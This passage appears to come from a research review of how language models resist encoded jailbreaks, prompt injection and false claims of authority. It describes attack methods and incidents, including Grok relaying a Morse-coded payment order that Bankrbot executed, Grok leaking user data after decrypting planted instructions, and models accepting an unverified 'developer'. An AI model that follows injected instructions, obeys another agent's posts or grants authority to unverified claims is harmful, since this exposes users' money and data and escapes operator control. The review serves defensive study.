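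A stronger argument is that Fable 5.1 was safer in one respect. Under tree search, its rate on child-safety requests was 5.5%, down from 10.2% for Fable 5, and a stronger attacker should not have lowered that rate. Franco defends the direction of the overall change but not its exact size. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco has not done so.

Fable 5 was the safest model under every judging rule, but the order of the other two depended on the rule. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes out of five were enough. Franco dropped iterative refinement for Fable 5.1 because of the cost and never ran the templates against that model. The study therefore has no evidence on how Fable 5.1 handles Base64, which is hard to infer from the model's poor result under persuasion.

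### Reasoning about the decoded request

Reasoning before answering, as o1 did with the ROT13 request, is one thing that could have closed the gap for known encodings. If a model can think only in its visible reply, an instruction not to print the decoded message keeps the plain English out of the context. But o1 could write the decoded message in its reasoning, where its safety training could apply.

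OpenAI trained this behaviour in stages:

1. Developers trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. They put the relevant safety policy into the system prompt and had the model reason its way to an answer. A second model that knew the policy filtered the results.
3. They deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall the policy without seeing it.
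4. They used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a reward from a model that had access to the policy.

In ordinary refusal training, a model has to learn a rule from examples. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* provides some evidence that it often learns a shallower one. When researchers sampled several answers to an unfamiliar jailbreak and kept the best, safety improved markedly as the number of samples grew. The models could respond safely, but refusal training did not make them do so reliably. Further tests suggested that the training had taught them superficial shortcuts. A shortcut based on how harmful requests usually look in English would fail on a request encoded in Base64.

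OpenAI later made its training depend less on the wording of the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training focused on refusals is brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent, and they propose training that focuses on the safety of the output. This should help with encoded requests, since encoding a question doesn't make a dangerous answer any safer.

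This shows that the mechanism can work in OpenAI's models. Something similar may happen in Fable 5.1, because Anthropic offers it only with reasoning switched on. But Franco's results on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 don't show whether either model decoded the requests before refusing them.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Classifiers could have stopped the encoded requests without changing the model's training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's input. Another checks the output as the model generates it and can cut off a reply partway through. The developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models use it to generate training examples for the classifiers.

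They then applied translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques to those examples, to train the classifiers on harmful content in many forms. They also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication or to disguise a reply so that nobody could understand it without the input. This directly addresses mismatched generalisation by extending the safety data to unusual forms of text.

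Participants in a bounty programme spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, some of them with encodings, and nobody found a method that worked on all ten target questions. But that version would have refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which made it close to unusable. An improved version, focused on chemical weapons, cut the success rate of a set of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The 86% is high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that had worked on a model without safety training. The improved version refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

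Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built the next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, after finding two weaknesses. Attackers had scattered fragments of a harmful request through a longer text, or told the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones so that the reply looked harmless when read alone. Base64 replies are easier to check because a classifier can decode them without seeing the request. To address the weaknesses, the researchers used a classifier that reads each reply together with the input that produced it.

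To reduce computation, a probe on the protected model's activations checks all traffic first and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The probe could also help when safeguards are less capable than the model they protect. If the model decodes an encoded request, its activations may contain some trace of the decoded meaning, so the probe would not need to decode the request itself.

| | 2025 design | 2026 design |
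|---|---|---|
| Compute cost, relative to the 2025 design | 100% | 3.5% |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 | 1 |
| Attack attempts | 695,000 | 198,000 |

The new version flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It clearly costs less than the older system, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four high-risk vulnerabilities, and finding one or none would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

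Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. Developers can rely less on this effect as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%.

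Anthropic now also uses classifiers against cyberattacks, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Fable 5 launched with such classifiers. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic had outside testers attack the cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. In its most successful sessions, the testers split a task into parts that looked innocent, and they needed a second, weaker model to complete an exploit. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan asked 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. These results don't include a separate success rate for encoded requests.

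### What a black-box test can't separate

Franco had access only to the text that each model returned, which doesn't show why a Base64 request failed. The model may have decoded the request and reasoned that it should refuse, or a classifier may have blocked it. Anthropic may also have added Base64 requests to its safety training, in which case neither reasoning nor a classifier was necessary.

The empty replies could mean that a classifier intervened, since a model that refuses normally writes something. They could also come from the hosted service through which Franco reached the models. Franco treats them as the model declining to engage, but the data also fit the other two explanations.

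The range of topics is better evidence that training contributed. Anthropic's published classifiers cover weapons and cyberattacks, but the templates also failed on hate speech, privacy and copyright. Training therefore probably explains much of the resistance, unless Anthropic runs broader filters that it hasn't described. Classifiers are a more plausible explanation in cybersecurity, where the templates succeeded 21 times on Opus 4.8 and never on Fable 5, and the success rate of tree search fell from 11.4% to 0.6%.

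A developer can separate the causes by switching the classifiers off, as Sharma and colleagues did with a sample of their red-teamers' prompts. The success rate was about 14% with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. An outsider could at least send harmless encoded requests as well, to check whether the system can decode them. Zhang and colleagues did this with small open models, but Franco's set contained only harmful requests.

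### Hexadecimal requests to open-weight models

Open-weight models make part of this easier to study, because researchers can run them without a company's classifiers. In a short AAAI paper, *Assessing Vulnerabilities in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models Through Hex Injection*, Gu and Liu (2025) tested models from Meta's Llama family and Google's Gemma 2. They put only the harmful topic in hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two characters, so that "Hi" becomes "48 69". The surrounding text was a role-play in plain English, and a control condition used the same role-play with the topic also in plain English.

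| Model | Topic in plain English | Topic in hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0% |

The paper's abstract reports a 94% success rate for "Llama 3 and 3.1 models", but that figure is for Llama 3.1 70B alone, where 47 of 50 prompts succeeded. In the control, role-play alone hardly ever worked on the two 70B models, which is convincing evidence, despite the small sample, that the encoding made the difference. On Gemma 2, role-play alone was enough for most prompts, and hexadecimal added only six successes out of 50.

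Gu and Liu expected the small models to be more vulnerable, but they were less so, because the 8B models often failed to decode the topic. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern with Base64 in 2023. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes a similar limitation in GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model. The model refused to explain how to cut down a stop sign when asked in plain English. It did not refuse when asked in Base64, but its encoded reply began with "definitely" and continued as near-nonsense.

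The contrast between 94% on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.17% on Opus 4.8 reflects more than the difference between open and closed models. Llama 3.1 is about two years older, and Gu and Liu combined the encoding with role-play, while Franco applied the two separately. Open weights do make one lasting difference, because anyone who runs their own copy of a model can leave out the classifiers. The only protection against an encoded request is then what the model learned in training.

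## Encoded instructions against Grok in 2026: a wallet transfer and a data leak

Safety training offers little protection when an encoded message asks for something models are supposed to do. On 4 May 2026, someone posted a message in Morse code to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok replied in plain English with a message that contained a payment order. Bankrbot, another company's trading agent, carried out the order and moved about 3 billion DRB tokens out of a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok.

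### How Grok came to have a wallet

Bankrbot lets people trade and send cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences, including in public posts on X. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) traces the DRB token to 7 March 2025, when a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DRB, short for DebtReliefBot, and the user launched it through Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot.

Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reports that, according to a Bankr developer who posts as 0xDeployer, whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. A person controls most accounts, but Grok's account posts whatever the model writes, and anyone on X can prompt the model.

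Bankr's developers had cut Grok off from their service in March 2025, after Grok issued 17 tokens through it, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025). According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a hard-coded rule to ignore Grok's replies, so that one language model could not pass injected instructions to another. The developers did not carry the rule over when they rewrote the agent.

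### The transfer

The wallet's permissions grew before the Morse message appeared. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, writes that the attacker sent the wallet a Bankr membership token, which lifted the normal transfer limits. CryptoSlate instead reports that the attacker found the token in the wallet. If Giskard is right, a stranger could lift the limits on someone else's wallet by sending it this token.

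The attacker then posted the Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply and included the tag that alerts Bankrbot to a post. Giskard reports that the attacker asked Grok only for a translation. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026), the attacker also asked Grok to relay the message to Bankrbot. The original post might settle this, but it has disappeared from X, and CryptoSlate could not examine it.

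Estimates of the tokens' value range from $150,000 to $200,000. SlowMist, a blockchain security firm, put it at $174,570, according to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards and later returned most of the money in other cryptocurrencies. 0xDeployer put the returned share at 80%, while BitcoinWorld reports 80–88%, with the rest treated as an unofficial reward for finding the flaw. By SlowMist's valuation, the attacker kept between $21,000 and $35,000.

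The transfer is well established, because Bankrbot announced it and the blockchain has a public record of it. The other details come from press accounts and from companies with an interest in the story, and these sources are not independent of each other. The AI Incident Database, which uses "reportedly" for nearly every step, relies on two articles, one of them Giskard's. BitcoinWorld summarises SlowMist's analysis, and the OECD's entry, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, is an AI-generated summary.

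### Where the safeguards failed

Grok decoded a short text, which is a normal request for a chatbot. Checking the decoded text for harmful content would probably not have helped, since Bankr's customers write payment orders all the time. A useful check would have had to look for text that another program might execute. CryptoSlate suggests such a filter for Grok's replies. To build it, xAI would need to know which bots read Grok's posts and what they accept as a command.

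The order worked because Grok repeated it. If the attacker had sent it to Bankrbot directly, it would presumably have applied to the attacker's own wallet. Bankrbot correctly identified the account that posted the order, but it mistakenly treated anything Grok's account posted as authorized by the wallet's owner. According to BitcoinWorld, SlowMist concluded that Bankr turned Grok's output directly into a transfer without adequately verifying identity or intent.

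Bankrbot then moved the tokens without asking for independent approval. Bankr's documentation describes a read-only mode and an option to restrict transfers to permitted recipients, and 0xDeployer pointed to a setting that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. But the account owner has to turn these protections on. Bankr creates wallets automatically, so an owner may not know they have one.

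The Morse code's role is the least certain part of the story. It may have helped the order get past a filter on Grok's input, or made the order look like a puzzle. Grok might also have repeated the same sentence if it had been written in plain English. None of these accounts compares Morse code with plain English, so the case is weak evidence that encoding defeats safeguards. It is much stronger evidence of what can happen when one agent obeys another's public posts.

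### Whether the transfer was a jailbreak

The transfer was not a jailbreak in the usual sense, because safety training does not teach models to refuse to translate Morse code or send tokens. It was harmful because the money belonged to someone else, which the wording of the order did not reveal. Training a model to refuse encoded harmful requests, as Anthropic's recent models usually do, would not have prevented it. Mismatched generalisation doesn't explain the case either, because the order probably would not have been refused in plain English.

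Prompt injection is a better description, at least for Bankrbot, which read a post written by Grok and followed a stranger's instruction in it. Grok's part is harder to classify, because the attacker was its user and it did what the user asked. Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming and technology site, places the incident between direct injection, where the user types the command, and indirect injection, where the command sits in outside material. That seems right for the incident as a whole, since the attacker typed a message to one agent to plant an instruction for the other.

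xAI could train Grok never to address commands to payment bots on a stranger's behalf. The same attack would then count as a jailbreak, although nothing about the money or the wallet would have changed. For a company deciding where to spend its effort, the label matters less than the fact that Bankrbot was the only part of the system that could stop the payment.

### Encrypted text on a web page

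In August 2026, Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* showed a case in which the encoding mattered more. It describes tests on Grok's web chat and Google's Gemini. Adversa AI, which sells security software for agents, withheld the working attack text.

In the Grok test, a user asked for a summary of a web page that contained encrypted text. Grok decrypted the text with its code-running tool and followed the instructions in it, sending the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation to an outside server. The user did not click on anything and saw no warning. Cyber Security News (2026) identifies the model as Grok 4.5 Fast.

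This was a prompt injection, and the user was the victim. In the Gemini test, the user supplied the encrypted text to jailbreak the model. Gemini, apparently running Gemini 3 Flash, gave instructions for an incendiary weapon, which it would normally withhold. A variant of the test got it to reveal its system prompt.

The data leak did not work on Gemini. Adversa AI's lead researcher, Rony Utevsky, explained in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* that programs Gemini runs can't reach outside websites. This restriction protected users' data even though the model could be fooled.

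Adversa AI reports that the attack on Grok still worked on 19 August and that the attack on Gemini had become much less successful since June, but it gives no success rates for either model. These results show that the attack was possible on live products, but they can't be compared with the percentages from the Base64 experiments.

### Checking text before the agent decodes it

The attack worked because the filter checked the text before the agent decrypted it. The filter inspects the page when it arrives, detects nothing harmful in the encrypted text and lets the page through. The agent then runs a program to decrypt the text, and the program's output contains the readable instructions. If no filter checks that output, the agent can act on them. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, compares this to hiding instructions in a language that the security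 system doesn't understand.

The same gap can occur with a string as simple as "SGkh", which is Base64 for "Hi!". A filter that checks only those four characters misses the message that the agent decodes. Decoding Base64 first takes little compute, but to read the encrypted page, a filter would have had to run the decryption, and Adversa AI says that content classifiers don't do this when they inspect text.

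A filter also needs a rule for text it can't read. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) explains that these filters find nothing harmful in encrypted text and so let it pass. In the Gemini test, the answer was also encrypted, so a filter on the output had the same problem.

Adversa AI adds a second explanation. It argues that a model trusts the output of a program it has just run more than it trusts a web page, so the decrypted instructions gain authority as well as escaping the filter. This is plausible, because Ye and colleagues found that stating where a text comes from can change the role a model perceives. But Adversa AI doesn't report testing the idea by putting the same readable instructions on the page in one trial and in a program's output in another. It also doesn't establish whether a weaker encoding would have got past the same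 filters. Without those controls, we can't tell how much of the result came from the filter's failure to read the encrypted text and how much from the model's misplaced trust in program output.

This timing problem explains the May transfer less well, because the order was in plain English by the time it reached Bankrbot. Bankrbot could read the order before carrying it out, but it had no rule that would have stopped the transfer.

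### Responses from xAI and Google

Adversa AI reported the Grok flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026, directly and through its bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer follow-up messages sent on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked 77 days after the first report. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did not respond to The Register.

xAI had received similar warnings before. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher who reported several ways to leak data from Grok in 2024, and whose reports xAI closed as "Informational". Willison also noted that Grok's system prompt then began with the user's name, X handle and location, so private details were in the model's context from the start of every conversation.

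Adversa AI did not tell Google about the Gemini result, because Google's vulnerability disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. Adversa AI says it can't tell whether new filters, a new model version or both explain the lower success rate. Arntz writes that Gemini "has made improvements", which could suggest a deliberate fix.

In response to the May transfer, Bankr added a stronger block on Grok's account, according to 0xDeployer. This closes the route the attacker used, but it doesn't cover other accounts run by language models that strangers can prompt.

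### Remedies and their costs

For the data leak, the most direct remedy is to check text again after the agent has decoded it. The host software can pass each program's output to a classifier before adding it to the model's context. The classifier doesn't need to break any encryption, because the agent has already decrypted the text.

Screening encoded text is difficult because agents constantly handle harmless Base64 in email attachments, images embedded in web pages, login tokens and source code. Suppose an agent service decodes 10,000 items a day, one of which is malicious. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items would raise about 100 false alarms for that one attack. At 0.05%, the share of production traffic that Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged, it would still raise about five. Blocking all unreadable text would be worse because it would stop much ordinary work. Adversa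 AI therefore recommends treating unreadable text that comes with instructions to decrypt it as "a review signal, never a blocking filter".

A second check can also miss instructions that look innocent. A request to open a web page and a payment order like the one Grok translated are both harmless in most contexts. Utevsky also points out that a program might combine several harmless-looking pieces into a harmful instruction, although Adversa AI has not demonstrated this.

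The host could instead track where text came from. If a web page supplied the encrypted text, the decrypted version would remain untrusted, and the host could restrict any action based on it. Adversa AI also suggests reading outside material in a separate context that has no tools or passwords and can return only structured data. Both methods limit the damage even when the classifier fails. They also make agents less useful, because an agent that works mainly from web pages will base most of its actions on untrusted text.

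A spending limit is the simplest protection for the wallet. Under a limit of $500 a day, moving $174,570 would have taken almost a year. The limit has to apply to a period as well as to each payment, or an attacker could just repeat a small transfer. It also has to stay in place when a stranger sends the wallet a membership token. The drawback is that customers can't make a large payment quickly. A list of approved recipients is stricter, but it prevents an agent from paying anyone new without a separate approval.

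Human confirmation would help in both cases. Nobody may have been watching Grok's wallet, but if a request for approval had gone unanswered, the payment would have failed, as it should have. Adversa AI likewise recommends that unattended agents refuse risky actions when no person is available to approve them. This takes away some of the automation that people want from an agent, and people who approve dozens of routine actions a day may stop reading the requests.

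Adversa AI wants the confirmation request to display the exact data that the agent is about to send, because many users would have agreed if Grok had asked only for permission to open another page. With the data displayed, the user in Adversa AI's test would have seen that their name, location and chat history were about to go to an unfamiliar server.

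## Users who claim to be developers or administrators

Bankrbot could at least identify the account that had posted the payment order. A model that receives the sentence "I am your developer" in a chat window usually has nothing to check it against. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) presented five models with a claim like this, and all five rejected it. When the user then asked the models to devise a way to test the claim, three of them accepted the user as a developer based on the answers.

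### A test that the model writes and marks

Abbas and Xu used the ordinary chat interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5, and ran Llama 3.2 on a Windows computer. With the first four, the user began by claiming to have been on the team that developed the model, and asked whether it could confirm this from the conversation alone. Each replied that it could not.

The user then asked the model for ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user. If the model wrote them, the user supplied answers and asked for a verdict of "Verified", "Not Verified" or "Cannot Verify". The researchers had prepared the answers outside the conversation, combining public information about the model family with detailed explanations of the engineering. The conversation with Llama was longer but followed the same pattern.

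| Model | Bare claim | Request for a test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Rejected | Refused | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Rejected | Wrote a test of knowledge | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Rejected | Wrote a developer test | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Rejected | Wrote a developer test | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Rejected | Wrote a developer test | Accepted the claim |

Claude said it could ask about internal details but had no authoritative record to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked questions but said that good answers would only show the user's knowledge, not confirm their identity. Qwen judged that the answers went beyond ordinary public knowledge, welcomed the user back as a member of the original team, and offered to help with the codebase. Llama concluded, without giving a formal verdict, that the user was its original developer, and proposed that they work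 together to protect its future.

Abbas and Xu write the procedure as three steps, in which M is the model, U the user and R the claimed role:

1. M(R) → Q. The model turns the claimed role into a set of questions, Q.
2. U(Q) → A. The user answers them.
3. M(Q, A) → verdict on R. The model marks the answers and declares whether the user holds the role.

These steps rely only on what is in the conversation. A bank can check a customer's password against a record it made beforehand. Mistral's question was about an undisclosed dataset, and the model had no record of the right answer, so the reply could be checked only for whether it sounded like something a developer would know.

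Asking harder questions would not verify a user's claim to be a developer or administrator, because a leaked document or another language model could supply a convincing answer, and even a correct answer shows only that the user knows something. Abbas and Xu call such a test a "model-issued pseudo-credential" and the mistaken acceptance of the claim "conversational false authentication".

Abbas and Xu report no trial with deliberately wrong answers, so Qwen and Mistral might have verified anyone who gave long, technical answers, even if they were wrong.

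### What the accepted identity changed

After the verdict, the researchers asked Qwen and Mistral whether it changed anything, including how much technical detail they would give, what they would refuse and which tools they could use. Both said it changed nothing. Abbas and Xu conclude that a model can misjudge who a user is and still correctly decide what that user is allowed to have.

The distinction is sound, but there is little evidence that Qwen and Mistral would have kept to it, because the researchers asked the models to describe their own behaviour. In a stronger test, the researchers would have sent each model a request it refuses from ordinary users, then repeated the request after the verdict.

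A model's text replies can be a poor guide to what it does with tools. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on two versions of 600 adversarial tasks. One version only described the agent's tools, and a judge decided whether the reply went along with the attack. The other gave the agent working tools in an isolated environment and checked for harmful changes, such as a deleted file or an email containing a secret. Across four system prompts, the agents caused harm in 2.9% of the cases where the same model had passed the text version, and in 3.1% of the cases where it had failed. The two versions also differed in format, which may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, a safe text reply barely predicted whether the agent would act safely, and a model's description of its own permissions is probably no more reliable.

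The evidence on Llama is more direct, because the user made concrete requests. After accepting the user as its developer, Llama claimed it could see its own settings, training data and deployment infrastructure. Some of this was wrong, since it described cloud servers while running on a Windows computer. Abbas and Xu therefore treat these statements as unsupported claims rather than leaked secrets. Llama still refused to give server names, internal network addresses, passwords for other services or similar secrets. But it could not look any of these up in a plain chat session, so the refusals don't show what it would do with access to them.

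The study is also very small. It reports one outcome per model, with no repeated runs to give success rates, and it doesn't identify the versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The results show that Qwen and Mistral can make this mistake, but not how often they make it or whether Claude and ChatGPT would always avoid it.

The mistake could do more damage in an agent that keeps notes. Suppose the library's agent quizzes the borrower, accepts her as the head librarian and saves a summary that lists her role as verified. A week later it may treat that note as an established fact, although its own guess was the only source. Abbas and Xu did not observe this, but to guard against it they propose storing each role with the name of its issuer, a level of assurance and an expiry date, in fields that the model's output cannot change.

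### The authorization verification gap

According to Abbas and Xu, Kulkarni and Tawade call the general problem the "authorization verification gap" in a June 2026 preprint. A model can change its behaviour in response to a claim about identity or permission, but it has no outside facts to check the claim against.

Neither training nor greater intelligence can enable the model to tell the real head librarian from the borrower if both type the same sentence into the same chat. The model receives identical input from both, so it will treat them alike.

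Training can still affect how much an unverified claim changes a model's answer. To measure this effect, researchers need to separate claims of authority from other kinds of pressure, and several kinds of authority from one another. *SoK* (2026) classifies prompt injections and distinguishes between claiming to be an insider, such as an administrator or the model's provider, claiming expert credentials, citing a third party who vouches for the request, flattering the model, and asserting that everyone else complies. Formatting that imitates a privileged role belongs to another class because it makes no claim in ordinary prose.

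### Authority compared with other kinds of persuasion

The largest experiments tested endorsement by a third party. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran 28,000 conversations with the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. The user asked the model for an insult or for instructions to synthesise lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. The researchers applied one of seven principles of persuasion from social psychology to the request, and compared each version with a control prompt of similar length and tone. In the authority version, the user said that a world-famous AI developer had promised that the model would help. In its control, the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI.

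In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. They asked about six regulated substances in 126,000 conversations. The table gives the compliance rate for the control prompt, then the rate with persuasion.

| Principle | GPT-4o mini, insult | GPT-4o mini, lidocaine | Three newer models, six substances |
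|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment (a milder request first) | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking (praise) | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity (little time left) | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
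| Unity (a shared identity) | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |

Invoking authority raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 18% to 84%, averaged over the two requests. On the Wharton School's website, Meincke and colleagues say this made the model "65% more likely to comply", but the increase was about 65 percentage points, so the model was more than four times as likely to comply.

The effect on the insult is convincing. In the control for commitment, the user made the request with no surrounding story, and it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 72% for the prompt with the famous developer. The lidocaine results are harder to interpret because GPT-4o mini was generally very sensitive to wording. The control prompts were meant to contain no persuasion, but their success rates ranged from 1% to 100%, and the control for liking got more answers than the authority prompt. Meincke and colleagues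 warn against ranking the seven principles for this reason. When they tested more insults and drugs, only commitment kept its place in the order.

Authority had a much smaller effect in the newer study, 10 percentage points. Part of the drop may reflect better training, or the models' reasoning, in which they sometimes identified an attempt at persuasion. But the researchers also changed the requests and the form of the authority. The new prompt described a scene in which either a famous dead chemist or a stranger meets a chemistry student and asks for the synthesis. This is clearly not a real endorsement, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

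The newer rates are also a poor guide to how often these models help people make drugs, because the researchers used a pilot to choose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. That was sensible, since persuasion can't raise a rate that is already 100%, but it selected the requests on which a change of wording was most likely to matter. The published summary combines the authority results for all three models, so it doesn't show which of them the famous chemist influenced most.

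Neither study had a user who claimed to be a developer or an administrator. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) has a design that offers a cleaner comparison for such claims, although it concerns messages between agents. One agent asks another to accept a figure as verified. In one version of the message, it also claims to be the coordinator of verification and certifies the figure in that role. The evidence is the same in both versions, so any consistent difference in the second agent's behaviour must come from the claimed role.

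Franco's one-shot persuasion attacks on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also combined appeals to authority with other framings, so their results don't show how often appeals to authority work alone.

### Claims of a role in security tests

Some SafeClawBench tasks are closer to what an attacker would say to a company's agent. In one, the user claims to lead an operations team that is reviewing an incident and asks the agent to read out the current access tokens for its service accounts. Tian and colleagues classify this as one of 100 direct attacks, meaning attacks in the user's own message.

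With a basic system prompt and no added defence, Claude Opus 4.7 went along with 1% of the direct attacks, compared with 20% for Qwen3.6-Plus, 21% for GLM-5.1, 28% for GPT-5.5 and 34% for Kimi K2.5. These rates cover the whole family of direct attacks. Tian and colleagues don't report a rate for impersonation alone, so we can't tell from them how much a claimed role contributes.

They also come from the text version of the test, in which a reply fails if it accepts the attacker's goal. Across the five models, 104 replies to direct attacks failed. A second check found evidence of harm, such as a disclosed secret or a commitment to an unsafe action, in 55 of them and found none in the other 49.

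Extra instructions in the system prompt helped most of the models. Across all six attack families, a layered set of rules about whose instructions to follow and what to check before acting reduced the failure rate from 28.0% to 9.1%. A short reminder before and after the user's message reduced it to 14.8%, though Claude Opus 4.7's rate was slightly higher with the reminder (10.3%) than without it (9.0%). Such rules can make an agent more suspicious of someone who claims to be the team leader, but the agent can't use them to verify the claim.

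Because all 600 tasks are attacks, an agent that refused every administrator would get a perfect score, even if it turned away a real team leader with a legitimate request. A fairer test would include matched cases in which the host had authenticated the user, and check that the agent did the work.

Giarrusso and colleagues report a separate rate for privilege escalation, but only on one small model. In an October 2025 study, they gave 48 students on a master's course two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model developed at their own university. The goals ranged from eliciting biased statements to extracting a hidden word. The researchers then labelled the techniques in 1,364 conversations.

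| Technique in the conversation | Successes | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 11 | 100 | 11.0% |
| Persuasion | 36 | 250 | 14.4% |
| No technique | 7 | 110 | 6.4% |

Privilege escalation worked only slightly better than asking directly, and with so few successes the difference could easily be due to chance. Most conversations also combined several techniques, so a success in the first row may be due more to another technique the student used. Besides claims about the user, the class includes telling the model that it is in developer mode or already jailbroken, and writing the request in capital letters. Citing an expert or an official body counts as persuasion instead, along with threats, urgency and emotional appeals.

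Minerva-7B is far weaker than the models that companies now use as agents, so the 11% is not an estimate for them. None of these studies tests the simplest case on its own, in which a user claims to be a current agent's administrator and asks for something only an administrator may have.

### When a claimed role should change the answer

Under an instruction hierarchy like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, a message in the user's turn has only a user's authority, even if its writer claims to be a developer. What people say about themselves can still help the model understand what they need, but it doesn't give them any new permission.

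If a borrower tells the library's agent that she is a professional cataloguer and asks how its classification codes work, the agent can reasonably give a more technical answer. If she made up the job, she has read a slightly difficult explanation, which harms nobody. The same claim should not let her edit the catalogue. ChatGPT's response to Abbas and Xu depended on a similar distinction, because good answers to technical questions are a sensible reason to continue at a technical level, whoever the user is.

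A claimed profession is harder to deal with when the information could cause harm. Someone who says she is a pharmacist and asks for the maximum dose of a common painkiller probably has a good reason, as do many people who are not pharmacists. The dose is printed on the packet, so a false claim gains little and a refusal would mostly inconvenience honest users. When the information could injure many people, the damage from one impostor could outweigh the benefit to honest professionals. Between these cases, a developer has to weigh how much the answer would help real professionals against what an impostor could do with it.

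The deployer can often remove uncertainty about who the user is. A hospital could restrict its assistant to logged-in staff and state in the system prompt that every user is a clinician. The model still could not check this, but the hospital would have done so, whereas a user who typed the same claim would offer no such assurance.

An agent usually needs less proof of a user's authority when the user asks it to do less. If a user says she is the administrator and tells a library's agent to stop sending overdue notices, the agent can pause them and alert the staff. If her claim is false, the notices will be only briefly delayed. The same rule would work poorly for an agent that runs something urgent, such as a hospital's alarm system, where stopping is itself harmful.

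For actions that need real permission, Abbas and Xu also want the decisive check to happen outside the model. They add that the application can show the model the user's authenticated identity in a field that neither the user nor the model can edit. This barely inconveniences the head librarian, who can log in to her own account and cancel the fee there.

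## Forged notices of authority in an agent's memory

A claim of authority typed into a chat normally has no effect after the conversation ends, but one stored in an agent's memory can affect sessions weeks later. An attacker might plant a false note in that memory through a web page or email that the agent reads. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested how file-management agents respond to such notes. Leong published the study in August 2026 and a heavily corrected version in October that withdraws or revises several of the original headline results.

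### One forged notice

In the main test, the agent had a tool for deleting files and two conflicting notes in its memory. One was a policy to preserve a project directory. The other was an order to delete it, under a heading that falsely claimed overriding system authority. In the comparison condition, the same order appeared without the heading. The permissive system prompt told the agent to consult its memory before acting and did not forbid deletion. The deletion tool was simulated, and a trial counted as a deletion if the model issued a properly formed call to it.

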